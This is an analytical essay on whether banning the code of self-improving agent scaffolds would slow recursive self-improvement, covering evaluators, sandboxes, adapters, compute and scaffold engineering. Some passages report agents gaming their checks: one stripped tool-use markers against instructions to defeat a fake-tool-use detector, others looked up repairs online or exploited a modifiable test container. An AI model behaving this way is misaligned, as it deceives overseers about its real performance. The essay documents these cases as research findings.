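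Training can turn a technique into a trained skill, an ability held in the model's weights, so that nobody has to write the method into a program. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights that learned both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold. On text classification it did about as well as Meta-Harness, a system in which a separate, much stronger model does the editing. A code ban can remove programs that use a technique, but the skill would remain in the model's weights.

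### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is a good example because its main technique is simple and new. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent are both more likely to edit agents with high test scores. Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, object that a score measures how well an agent fixes bugs, which may differ from how well it improves itself. A mediocre agent can have better descendants over time than a high-scoring one.

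They therefore judge an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The quantity they want to know is called clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. For an agent a, it is the expected score of the best agent in a's clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimated CMP(a) = P(a) / (P(a) + F(a))

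P(a) is the number of tests that a and its descendants have passed, and F(a) is the number they have failed. Suppose two agents each have two children:

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| **Agent B** | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B to become the next parent, because A's own score is higher. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose B. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centered near that agent's estimate and chooses the agent with the highest draw, since the highest estimate could be a fluke. The distribution is wide for a clade with few tests and narrows as the budget runs out. If A and B were the only candidates, it would choose B more than nine times in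 ten at the start of a run.

The pooled score is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best agent in the clade. The system partly corrects for this by testing agents that are doing well more often, so they count for more in the average. After every step, it also decides whether to create a new agent or run one more test on an existing one, while the Darwin Gödel Machine puts every new agent through ten tasks at once, even if it fails the first nine. The system's complete procedure takes 24 lines of pseudocode.

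Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same models and a limit of 800 tests. The SWE-bench results come from a sample of 60 tasks.

| | SWE-bench | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
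| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, a difference that could easily be luck. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's time savings are much larger, but they come partly from running many edits and tests at once, which has little to do with judging agents by their descendants.

Better evidence for the technique is how well each system's way of judging agents predicted the best score their descendants reached. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade estimate and 0.28 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses an agent's own score. Those figures give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, they are 0.51 and 0.41. The new rule probably chooses better parents, but how much it improves the final agent is uncertain.

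### Whether models can find improvements themselves

The reply is weaker if a leading model can find useful improvements without being given the technique. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, a folder of every earlier scaffold with its scores and full logs. The agent chose what to read and then wrote new scaffolds, with no rule for which earlier scaffold to build on.

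On text classification, the best scaffold Meta-Harness found scored 48.6 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the best one designed by people. Meta-Harness also matched two systems with more elaborate search rules after a tenth as many trials. But it needed the logs. When the agent saw only code and scores, its best scaffold reached 41.3 percent on the tasks used for the search, compared with 56.7 percent with the logs. Showing a model everything is a technique too, though a very simple one. Lee and colleagues think it became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents improved enough to use so much material. That suggests a stronger model can partly make up for a simpler search method, although they did not compare Meta-Harness with the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

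*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured system, AHE. It began with a scaffold whose only tool was the command line. After each round, one agent turned the logs into reports on what had gone wrong, and another edited the scaffold and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or break. The next round tested those predictions, and the system undid edits that had not worked. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 percent. OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 71.9 percent.

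The resulting scaffold also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points. Lin and colleagues tested parts of it by adding each one separately to the starting scaffold. The new memory, which held 12 short lessons from earlier failures, brought the score to 75.3 percent, while the new instructions lowered it to 67.4 percent. These discoveries are useful, but AHE had help with some of them, because it began with some skills that another agent had collected from public coding agents.

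Both systems used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to search for improvements and to report results, which can make an improvement look more general than it is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* and ask whether repeated attempts would work better with the same amount of computing. They ran AHE for five rounds without the agent that collects public skills. When no test results were available, the evolved scaffold averaged 67.4 percent across three models, slightly below the starting scaffold's 68.2. Making five attempts with the starting scaffold and letting the model choose the best gave 72.3 percent. Because they tested a reduced version of AHE, this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that some apparent discoveries come mostly from trying again. On the long, unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, however,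 scaffold editing beat repeated attempts by 80 percent.

Even genuine gains may be gains in reliability. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness to improve a scaffold for predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. The new scaffold raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the model had one attempt per case, but raised the share of cases it solved at least once in 64 attempts by only 3 points. The model could already solve most of those cases and now did so more often. Greater reliability is still valuable on long tasks.

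Sometimes a scaffold does let a model complete tasks it couldn't before. On a question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold used its second search to repeat the question and never found the necessary article in 128 attempts. The improved one searched for a name that the first search had turned up, and found the article 125 times. A model discovered this technique, which can be described in one sentence.

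#### Improving the model as well as the scaffold

*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents more freedom. Six leading models each tried to improve a small open-weight model on five benchmarks, with eight graphics processors and 16 to 24 hours per benchmark. They could change the small model's training data and training program, and on two benchmarks they could also edit the scaffold. The small model's average score rose from 22.7 percent to between 31.0 and 38.3 percent, depending on which model did the work, and Kimi K3 achieved the highest score. The developer's own trained version of the small model averaged 47.3 percent.

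The researchers also ran Kimi K3 with permission to edit only the scaffold. Its score rose from 32.9 to 38.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and stayed at 8.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In an unrestricted run on SWE-bench, Kimi K3 reached 51.7 percent without editing the scaffold, so most of the available improvement on that benchmark came from training. On Terminal-Bench, a run that changed the data and training scored 13.5 percent, and one that also changed the scaffold scored 22.4 percent. Scaffold edits may therefore become useful only after the model has improved, though each result comes from a single run.

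Most of the changes were modest. The agents filtered training examples, adjusted training settings, and repaired parts of the scaffold that misread the model's output. In one run, GPT-6 Astra found that the scaffold was using the wrong Python installation, and fixing this raised the number of practice tasks solved from 45 to 55 out of 150. None of this required a new theory of search, and a competent programmer reading the logs might have done the same.

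*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a system can find better ways to search. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also edit the procedure that proposes improvements. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance across generations. An improvement procedure developed on the tasks of reviewing papers and designing robot rewards also helped with grading mathematics. But the researchers kept the rule for choosing parents fixed in their main experiments, so those results don't show whether a system would develop a rule for judging agents by their descendants.

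### Published, secret and rediscoverable techniques

Restricting code has different effects depending on where else someone could get the technique.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule is in a conference paper, with the formula and pseudocode. A recent model may already have learned it in training, and someone using an older model can paste in the relevant page. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the general idea of algorithms that generate and test modified versions of themselves back to Schmidhuber's work in 1987.

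An experiment with much simpler techniques suggests that a written explanation can largely replace code. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three small models to forget classic algorithms, then gave them programming problems that called for those algorithms. One model's average success rate was 30.1 percent without hints and 72.5 percent with a step-by-step explanation in plain language. With such explanations, two of the three models recovered all 20 algorithms at least once. Removing a repository while the paper remains available would therefore do very little to stop others from using the technique. Goemans and colleagues observed that recipes for scaffolds spread freely once people know them.

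The agent ForgeCode scored 81.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6, ahead of Meta-Harness's 76.4 percent. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from ForgeCode's public code and suspect it depends on components outside the repository. If they are right, the company's secrecy protects those components, and an order to take down the public repository would not affect them.

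A code restriction could matter if such components leaked. The code might briefly be the only source of the technique, and a quick takedown could limit how many people got it. But anyone with a copy could ask a model to explain the technique in a few paragraphs, and a rule against sharing the code would not stop people from sharing the explanation.

**A technique that models can rediscover.** Under a ban, people would have to spend time and money repeating the search. AHE took about 32 hours, and a Meta-Harness search takes a few hours. They would also need a capable model and an evaluator, which the ban would leave available. Lessons from failed tasks and repairs to tools clearly belong in this category, but it is harder to say which other techniques do. In the forgetting experiment, nine of the 20 algorithms, mostly the more complicated ones, were not recovered by any of the three models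 without hints. However, the models had only 4 to 12 billion weights, so this is weak evidence about what a leading model could find.

Restricting code is therefore most likely to work while the code is the only source of a technique, when nobody has described the technique and models can't readily find it. The defender can answer that these may be the techniques to worry about, and that even a brief delay is valuable. This is reasonable, but it supports controlling the first release of a technique in any form rather than banning a codebase that is already public.

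The defender can also argue that techniques will still matter as models improve. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* points out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, instead of removing them. If each generation of models needs new scaffold techniques, there will always be some that are not yet widely known. But models may increasingly do the redesigning themselves, as they did in Meta-Harness and AHE.

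A stronger answer is that public code helps researchers invent the next technique. Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine on the Darwin Gödel Machine's released code, which gave them a working system to modify and a fair baseline. Without it, they would have had to rebuild the older system and show that their copy performed as well. A code ban could slow such research even if it didn't suppress published techniques. The delay would probably be modest because a coding model could do much of the rebuilding. It would mainly affect researchers who work in the open.

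## The reply that the danger lies in tooling

A defender of a code ban could concede that techniques spread too easily to suppress, and still object that a self-improving agent needs far more than its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer loop is short, but it can't improve anything without the equipment around it:

- **An evaluator**, such as SWE-bench, to score each new agent.
- **Isolated machines**, where agents can run untested code without damaging anything else or finding the answers.
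- **A connection**, often called an adapter, which is the code that gives each task to the scaffold and passes its answer to the tests.
- **Computing**, meaning the model calls and processor time for thousands of trials.

If this equipment is hard to replace, someone who rebuilds the program for tens of dollars still doesn't have a working system. But that helps the case for a code ban only if the ban would also take away the equipment.

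### Why the evaluator sets the ceiling

If an evaluator's tests accept certain wrong answers, an edit that produces more of those answers raises the agent's score, and the search builds on that edit. Once the tests no longer separate better agents from worse ones, more cycles produce only lucky scores and cheating.

Zhang and colleagues saw this in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their agents sometimes wrote out an invented command and its result instead of using a tool. The researchers wanted the system to fix this, so they had markers added to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the tool use was faked. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two edits because it had removed the markers, against instructions, so the check could no longer detect faked tool use. An agent that had made real progress on the problem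 scored 1.67. This happened even though the researchers had hidden the checking code, having found that agents cheated more often when they could see it.

Even rare cheating can mislead a search that favors high scores. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Only ten of 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, but those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs.

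Good tests take a lot of work, even for ordinary programming. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3 percent. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. A year later, 26 of those still had tests that accepted incorrect fixes.

Checks also have a theoretical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the most general case, no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. The proof applies when programs can run indefinitely and proposed changes can adapt to the check. With a time limit and a finite number of proposals, a perfect check is possible, but only for the measured score. The Darwin Gödel Machine has both limits, so its practical problem is whether the score measures the right thing.

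### Whether a coding model can write the evaluator

SWE-bench would still be available, so someone rebuilding a coding agent would need a new evaluator only to improve the agent at something existing benchmarks don't cover.

Coding models are noticeably worse at writing tests than at writing programs. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave six models detailed specifications for 165 of the ProgramBench programs, asked for a full set of tests for each, and ran the tests on copies of the programs with one deliberate fault each. The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5 percent of the faults, at an average cost of $10.56 per program. Programs that the same model wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8 percent of the reference tests. Its own tests were nearly all valid, but they missed many combinations of inputs. Newer models would probably do better,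 and a bigger budget would probably help too, since GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 31.3 to 46.5 percent when it reasoned for longer.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues asked models for something closer to an evaluator, a program that judges whether an agent has completed a task. The model had the task and its starting files but no solution. They measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa,

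κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of verdicts that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. Their system, Veritas, scored 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified. If half the attempts were correct and Veritas passed half, that would mean agreement on 86 percent of them. On Terminal-Bench it managed only 0.47.

Veritas is itself a scaffold that adds a list of the evidence the judging program will see, a library of rules for particular fields, and nine short principles for writing checks. With these additions and the same model, Claude Code's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 0.24 to 0.59. So part of the skill of writing evaluators also lies in code and text that people can copy. The judging programs' mistakes were mostly rejections of correct work, which waste good edits but harm a search less than rewarding bad ones.

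*Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes another approach, in which an agent builds a coding benchmark from a software team's past changes. The agent accepts the benchmark only if models known to be stronger score higher on it. This avoids checking every task by hand, although the benchmark might reflect the quirks of those models.

A poor evaluator can make a rebuilt agent look excellent. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding models built agents from written requirements. New agents that finished development with scores of 90 or more averaged only 9.9 on cases held back for the final test. This is a good reason to distrust reports of success on tests that the model rebuilding the agent helped to write.

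### Why research is harder to test than code

A code test checks whether a program does what somebody has already decided it should do, but in open-ended research nobody knows the right answer yet. A promising result may fail at a larger scale, and finding out can take an expensive training run. Researchers can also get a clear answer to a question that wasn't worth asking.

Some research has a usable measure. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes autoresearch, a program in which an agent changes the training code of a small language model, trains it for a few minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. The program ran about 700 experiments, found about 20 changes that carried over, and cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. But a person had already chosen the goal and the measure. The post argues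 that "taste is not a metric", and that current agents can do much of the engineering in AI research but struggle to choose original and useful directions.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, ranks evaluators by reliability, from programs that check mathematical proofs down to a model's confidence in its own work. It finds that systems with more reliable evaluators have generally improved more, though it calls this a pattern and not a measured law. It also describes an experiment in which models criticized their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each round fell by 55 percent, but a single outside check in the third round restarted their progress. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further and proposes as a "law" that the ability to check results, rather than the models' competence, determines where self-improvement can work.

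At least for now, the lack of a good evaluator for open-ended research is therefore a real obstacle for everyone, including people who have the original code of a self-modifying agent.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with strict time limits, so that a bad edit couldn't damage the host computer. A reckless person could skip this precaution. Skipping the isolation that keeps agents away from the answers would be harder, because without it the scores mean little.

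When Liu and Han let agents use the web during early runs on SWE-bench, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the existing repair online in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts passed 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for attempts in which the models never went online. Liu and Han threw those results away and blocked the network.

Answers can leak from inside the sandbox too. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that some task files included the project's later history, which contained the correct repair. After they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report that an exploit scored 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks, because the official tests ran in a container that the agent could modify.

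A coding model can recreate this tooling. Docker is free, and blocking a network or deleting a project's later history takes a few commands. The model might omit these precautions, because a leak raises the score and produces no error message. But published papers now explain why they are needed, and a rebuilder or a coding model can read those papers.

### Connecting the scaffold to the tests

The adapter can greatly affect how many tasks an agent solves. Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 programming tasks. In the version of the study that Liu and Han cite, it solved 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. The current version, which averages three runs of each, reports 19.3 and 71.2 percent.

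SWE-bench requires a patch, a text file that lists the exact lines to remove and add. The minimal adapter put OpenClaw in the right environment, sent it the task, and left the model to write the patch itself. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make a patch unusable, and 69.1 percent of the patches could not be applied. With the full adapter, the model edited the project's files directly, and a separate program used Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, to produce the patch. Fewer than 1.5 percent of these patches could not be applied.

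The minimal adapter solved 19.3 percent of tasks, but only 30.9 percent of its patches could be applied, so about 62 percent of the usable patches solved their tasks. The same calculation gives about 72 percent for the full adapter. The tasks with usable patches may have been easier, but most of the 52-point gap between the adapters' solve rates probably came from good repairs that could not be applied and tested.

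Besides lowering the scores, a fault like this could lead a self-improving system to use its search cycles learning to format patches, or to discard a real improvement because the resulting patch had a wrong line number.

This is still the easiest of the four requirements to recreate. Each scaffold's adapter needs only five functions, such as creating an agent and sending it a task, and Zheng and colleagues have released the adapters they used. The crucial fix can be described in one sentence. Someone who didn't know it would quickly see that something was wrong, because two-thirds of the patches would fail with an error.

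### Computing

The Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, roughly 460 times the $48 estimated earlier for rewriting a program of that size. The two simplified versions, one without self-improvement and one without the archive, cost about $10,000 each.

Most of the money went on testing. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. At that rate, testing the roughly 40 agents that entered the archive would cost about $14,000, not counting failed agents or the longer tests for the best ones. Running 60 Polyglot tasks with the cheaper o3-mini cost $5.

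Prices have since fallen sharply. Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their 350 tasks in a scaffold called Hermes Agent for $36, about ten cents per task, and it solved 81.7 percent. At that rate, the 2,400 attempts that made up the $14,000 would cost about $250. The tasks aren't the same, and a stronger model might have to do the editing, but a comparable search today would probably cost hundreds of dollars instead of tens of thousands. *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports an even cheaper case, in which an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 improving a scaffold for Kimi K3 and raised the number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 69 to 79 out of 89.

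The need for computing power is therefore a weak barrier to repeating the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a strong one to running the largest searches. In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof arrived 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, a single agent would need about a century to do the same amount of work.

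The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem and about 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, so the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The internal model's real cost is unknown, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives also spoke of "millions of dollars".

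The agents were searching for a proof, not rewriting their own scaffolds. They also had an unusually good evaluator. The proof took another 17 hours to put into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even so, the search shows how little the coordinating program matters at this scale. A coding model could write software to start 10,000 agents and pass messages between them, but its owner would still need millions of dollars and a model as good as OpenAI's. Some hard problems take less. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

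### What is only more code

| Requirement | Can a coding model recreate it? | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to the tests | Yes | Very little |
| Isolated machines | The software, yes | Very little at small scale, since machines can be rented |
| Evaluator for programming | In part, but good ones are already public | Reliable tests for new kinds of task |
| Evaluator for open-ended research | Not yet | A sound way to judge which results matter |
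| Computing for a small search | No | A few hundred dollars |
| Computing for a very large search | No | Millions of dollars, and access to a leading model |

A code ban would not keep people from getting the adapter and the sandbox software, because these, like the agent itself, are short programs that a model can write from a description. Research evaluators and large-scale computing are harder to get, as the defender says, but neither is in the files that the ban would remove. Someone with the original Darwin Gödel Machine and $500 is no closer to a search on OpenAI's scale than someone who has to rebuild the program first.

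The defender could propose banning the public evaluators as well. That would hinder small self-improving systems more than removing their code would, since models still write tests badly. But developers and outside researchers use the same benchmarks to find out what new models can do, so the ban would also make dangerous progress harder to notice.

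## The reply that the danger lies in accumulated engineering

Someone with the right technique, good tests and enough computing power could still build a poor agent. A defender of a code ban can argue that a mature codebase contains thousands of small fixes, most of them added after something went wrong, and that no short specification records them. On this view, a quick rewrite such as the early claw-code would look like the original but perform worse. ProgramBench gives this argument some support, because most of the programs that models rebuilt in it failed to reproduce some of the original's behavior.

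The thousands of fixes do exist. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines five open-source coding agents that received about 22,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in less than a year. Roughly 30 percent of this work was fixing bugs. OpenCode alone had 716 releases in 278 days.

It is less clear what the fixes buy. There are at least four possibilities:

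- **More tasks solved.** If a search tool misses some files, repairing it may let the agent fix a bug that it would otherwise have failed to find.
- **Lower cost.** Trimming useless output saves tokens even if the result stays the same.
- **Reliability over long runs.** Restarting a stalled agent matters little in a ten-minute job and a great deal in a ten-day one.
- **Coordination.** Preventing agents from overwriting each other's work matters only when several share a project.

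### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

If the fixes help an agent solve tasks, later releases of a scaffold should beat earlier ones with the same model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested this on 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. They ran every release with the same open-weight Qwen model on their own server, so the weights could not change. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 attempts, with a limit of 600 seconds per attempt.

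The releases solved 30.5 percent of the tasks on average, with no significant trend over time. One of the earliest had the best score, 39 percent. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Later releases sent the model longer instructions and took 18 percent more turns. Because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every turn, the two increases compound.

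The scores did vary by more than luck would explain. Two runs of the same release agreed on 87.7 percent of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about

½ × √(0.123 / 50) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

for each release's average. Chance alone would typically spread 35 equally good releases over about 10 points, but the actual scores ranged from 23 to 39 percent. Some releases were probably better than others, then, but the later ones weren't consistently better.

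Some of the changes were harmful. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4, with rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting their output to the model. Both versions solved 26 percent of the tasks, but the new one used 52 percent more tokens. It had passed all the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how the agent behaved. The defender can point out that releases with more new features tended to score higher (correlation 0.44), although they also cost more to run.

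This is the most direct test of the reply so far, but it covers only one product with one model. The ten-minute limit meant the study could not detect benefits that appear only in long runs, and it may have penalized later releases for taking more turns. Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, and the study leaves out its first few releases, so even the oldest version tested contained a lot of earlier engineering. The flat scores suggest that further fixes added little, but they don't show that a scaffold written from scratch would do as well. The nearly equal performance of mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code is better evidence that it would.

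A comparison of two Claude Code releases supports the same conclusion. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release, and it solved 34 of their 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release. The old release cost less than half as much per attempt, largely because it did not turn on the model's extended reasoning by default. Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but a year of work on one of the most popular coding agents produced no obvious gain.

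The engineering might matter more on longer tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a plain loop of acting and reading the result. GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions and rate them before it takes one. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. METR adds that people mostly use these products interactively, while its tests ran without human involvement, so some of the products' engineering could not help.

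The defender is right that interface faults can hide a model's ability, and even small ones can matter a great deal, but removing them evidently doesn't take a huge codebase. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a simple single-agent scaffold designed mainly to remove mismatches between what the model intends and what the scaffold carries out. It matched or beat the models' officially reported scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases.

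### Whether the fixes lower the cost

Scaffolds have more room to improve in token use than in the share of tasks solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points.

But a larger codebase isn't reliably cheaper to run. Liu and Han found that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. This helps explain why Claude Code was so expensive with GLM-5.3-Flash. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and it used the most tokens despite sending the shortest instructions. A rebuilt scaffold could therefore cost more or less than the original, depending on the model,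 and its owner would find out which from the first bill.

### Keeping a long run going

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and old search results and test logs fill this window as an agent works. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a way to free up space. In the control version of Lewis's scaffold, the model received the full conversation at every step, and the run ended when the window was full, even if the repair was incomplete. The other version began shortening old tool results once the text filled half the window. It kept the four newest results whole and cut older ones down to their beginning and end, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubled.

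With a small window of 20,480 tokens, the number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The gain shrank as the window grew:

| Context window (tokens) | Control | Shortened results |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The fix compensates for a shortage of context space and doesn't improve success rates on these tasks when there is plenty. The control was also a weak baseline, since Claude Code and OpenCode already condense long conversations.

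Most of this gain seems to come from one idea that anybody can restate. But the improved version also detected repeated or stalled work and guarded against a few common command problems, and Lewis did not test these parts separately. Lewis had also chosen the settings during earlier development, which included runs on the same families of benchmarks. Still, the settings are a handful of numbers printed in the paper, and without retuning they raised the number of tasks solved by three other models from 22 to 53, 16 to 25 and 32 to 54. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search found a related fix by itself when it made the agent summarize its earlier work.

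Some fixes for much longer runs are just as easy to describe. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports 12-hour runs with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. In one setup, the scaffold has the agent write down a goal at the start and mark it complete only after checking the result. Another, the Ralph loop, repeatedly starts the agent on the task. Both often beat the standard scaffold, though not on every task or with both models.

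Models can also find fixes by reading the records of past runs. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved a scaffold this way. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored 35.6 percent on a benchmark for AI assistants using the improved scaffold, up from 30.0 percent. Someone rebuilding a scaffold could therefore recover some of the lost engineering without human programmers, at least the fixes for faults common enough to show up in the records.

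### When the engineering moves into the weights

Developers often train a model on records of successful work in a particular scaffold. The model learns to solve tasks, but it also learns the scaffold's conventions, such as its tool names, its command format and when to stop exploring and start editing. Some of the engineering is then in the weights as well as in the code. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that a model trained on its own records kept the benefits of improvements to its scaffold after the researchers removed those improvements, although this depended on the model's size.

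Such a model may do badly in a different scaffold. Liu and Han cite losses of as much as 29 points, a figure that comes from Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*. They compared open-weight models with the base models from which other developers had trained them, using SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, base | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
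| Nebius, trained from it on OpenHands records | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, base | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it on OpenHands records | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model fell 29 points, from 49.7 percent in OpenHands to 20.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent. Its base model lost 11 points in the same move, so the training probably accounts for about 18 of the 29. The Nebius model still beat its base model in every scaffold, so it lost only part of the benefit of its training. SWE-Lego lost more, 44 points in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not read the format in which the model wrote its tool calls.

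These losses are good evidence for the defender. Someone rebuilding a scaffold for a model trained on the original has to reproduce its conventions as well as its features, and a specification that describes only what the program does would leave out many of those conventions. The rebuilt agent might then do worse even if its code were excellent.

The conventions aren't secret, however, when the training records are public. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) released 107,000 records of work in OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, and a coding model could probably learn the format from a few of them. An exact copy may not be necessary either. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model on 576 records from one release of Claude Code, which raised its score in that release from 42.8 to 52.8 percent. The trained model scored 54.6 percent in a newer release with different tool definitions. In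 less similar scaffolds, training raised the score by only 1.6 points in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent.

Rebuilders can also adapt the scaffold to the model. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a trained model that solved 24.7 percent of a set of programming tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0 percent in a scaffold developed alongside the model. Developers can reduce the problem by training a model in many scaffolds, which *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found helps it cope with unfamiliar ones.

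The Darwin Gödel Machine would hardly have this problem, because it used general-purpose models that nobody had trained on its scaffold. A rewrite would have no learned conventions to match. The danger is greater for someone rebuilding a commercial agent whose developer trains the model on the agent's scaffold.

### Large fleets of agents

The reply is probably strongest for hundreds of agents that work together for days or weeks, because rare faults matter much more there. If a fault stops an agent once in every 1,000 days of work, someone who tests one agent for a week will almost certainly miss it, but 300 agents working for two weeks will run into it about four times. Each stalled agent may also hold up others that need its results. A rebuilder can find a wrong tool name in minutes, but may need to run a whole fleet to find a fault like this.

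Companies that run fleets describe this kind of difficulty. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that hundreds of its agents worked on a single codebase for weeks. According to Fortune (2026), the agents acted as planners, workers and judges, coordinated by a custom layer of software. Cursor writes that keeping them coordinated and focused took "extensive experimentation", and that they still needed periodic fresh starts. It also found that the prompts mattered more than the scaffold or the models. A rebuilder who had never seen those prompts might have to repeat much of the experimentation. Anthropic, which worked with separate agents for planning, writing and evaluating code, also reports that scaffold design substantially affects long coding runs. Both companies describe their own systems, so these accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

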